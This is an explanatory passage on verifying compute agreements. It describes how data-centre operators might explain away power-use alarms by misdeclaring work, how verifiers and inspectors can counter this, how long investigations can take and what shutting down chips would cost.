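An operator may also explain high power use by declaring extra work after the alarm. The verifier can re-execute this work to confirm that it gives the stated results, but this does not always show that the chips performed all of it. Baker and colleagues describe operators who claim to have run the same job more often than they did, submit code with calculations that they never ran, or declare inference whose answers they could predict with less computation. The verifier can look for duplicate jobs and demand intermediate results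 as well as final answers. Baker and colleagues consider the skipped calculations the hardest to detect.

Explanations also have to make sense for all the servers together. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server's readings fit either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while another's fit either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims the smaller amount for each server but performed the larger one. It uses the results of 100 operations of each job to support the claim and hides the other 100 of each. The verifier can counter this by rejecting combinations of explanations that would divide the work inefficiently.

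Inspectors can then concentrate on the panels, chips or jobs involved. For suspected undeclared chips, they would trace cables, count equipment, and interview the people who install and maintain it. For a suspected hidden job, they would interview the engineers and cluster managers, who would know more about it. Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors review the code when activity doesn't match any approved signature, but they leave open how much access inspectors should get.

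The time available to investigate an alarm depends on the suspected cheat. At 40% utilisation, 2,000 undeclared H100s would need about 145 days to perform 10^25 operations. If all 16,000 declared chips were secretly training, they would need only 18 days, so an investigation that took a month would end after the run.

In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would allow the verifier to demand that some or all of the chips be switched off during the investigation. At their assumed price of $2 an hour for an H100, shutting down the example facility would cost about $770,000 a day. That may be acceptable when readings from several instruments suggest a large training run, but not after every false alarm. They also suggest partial penalties for discrepancies that remain unexplained, so that an operator can't build up a large violation from many small ones.
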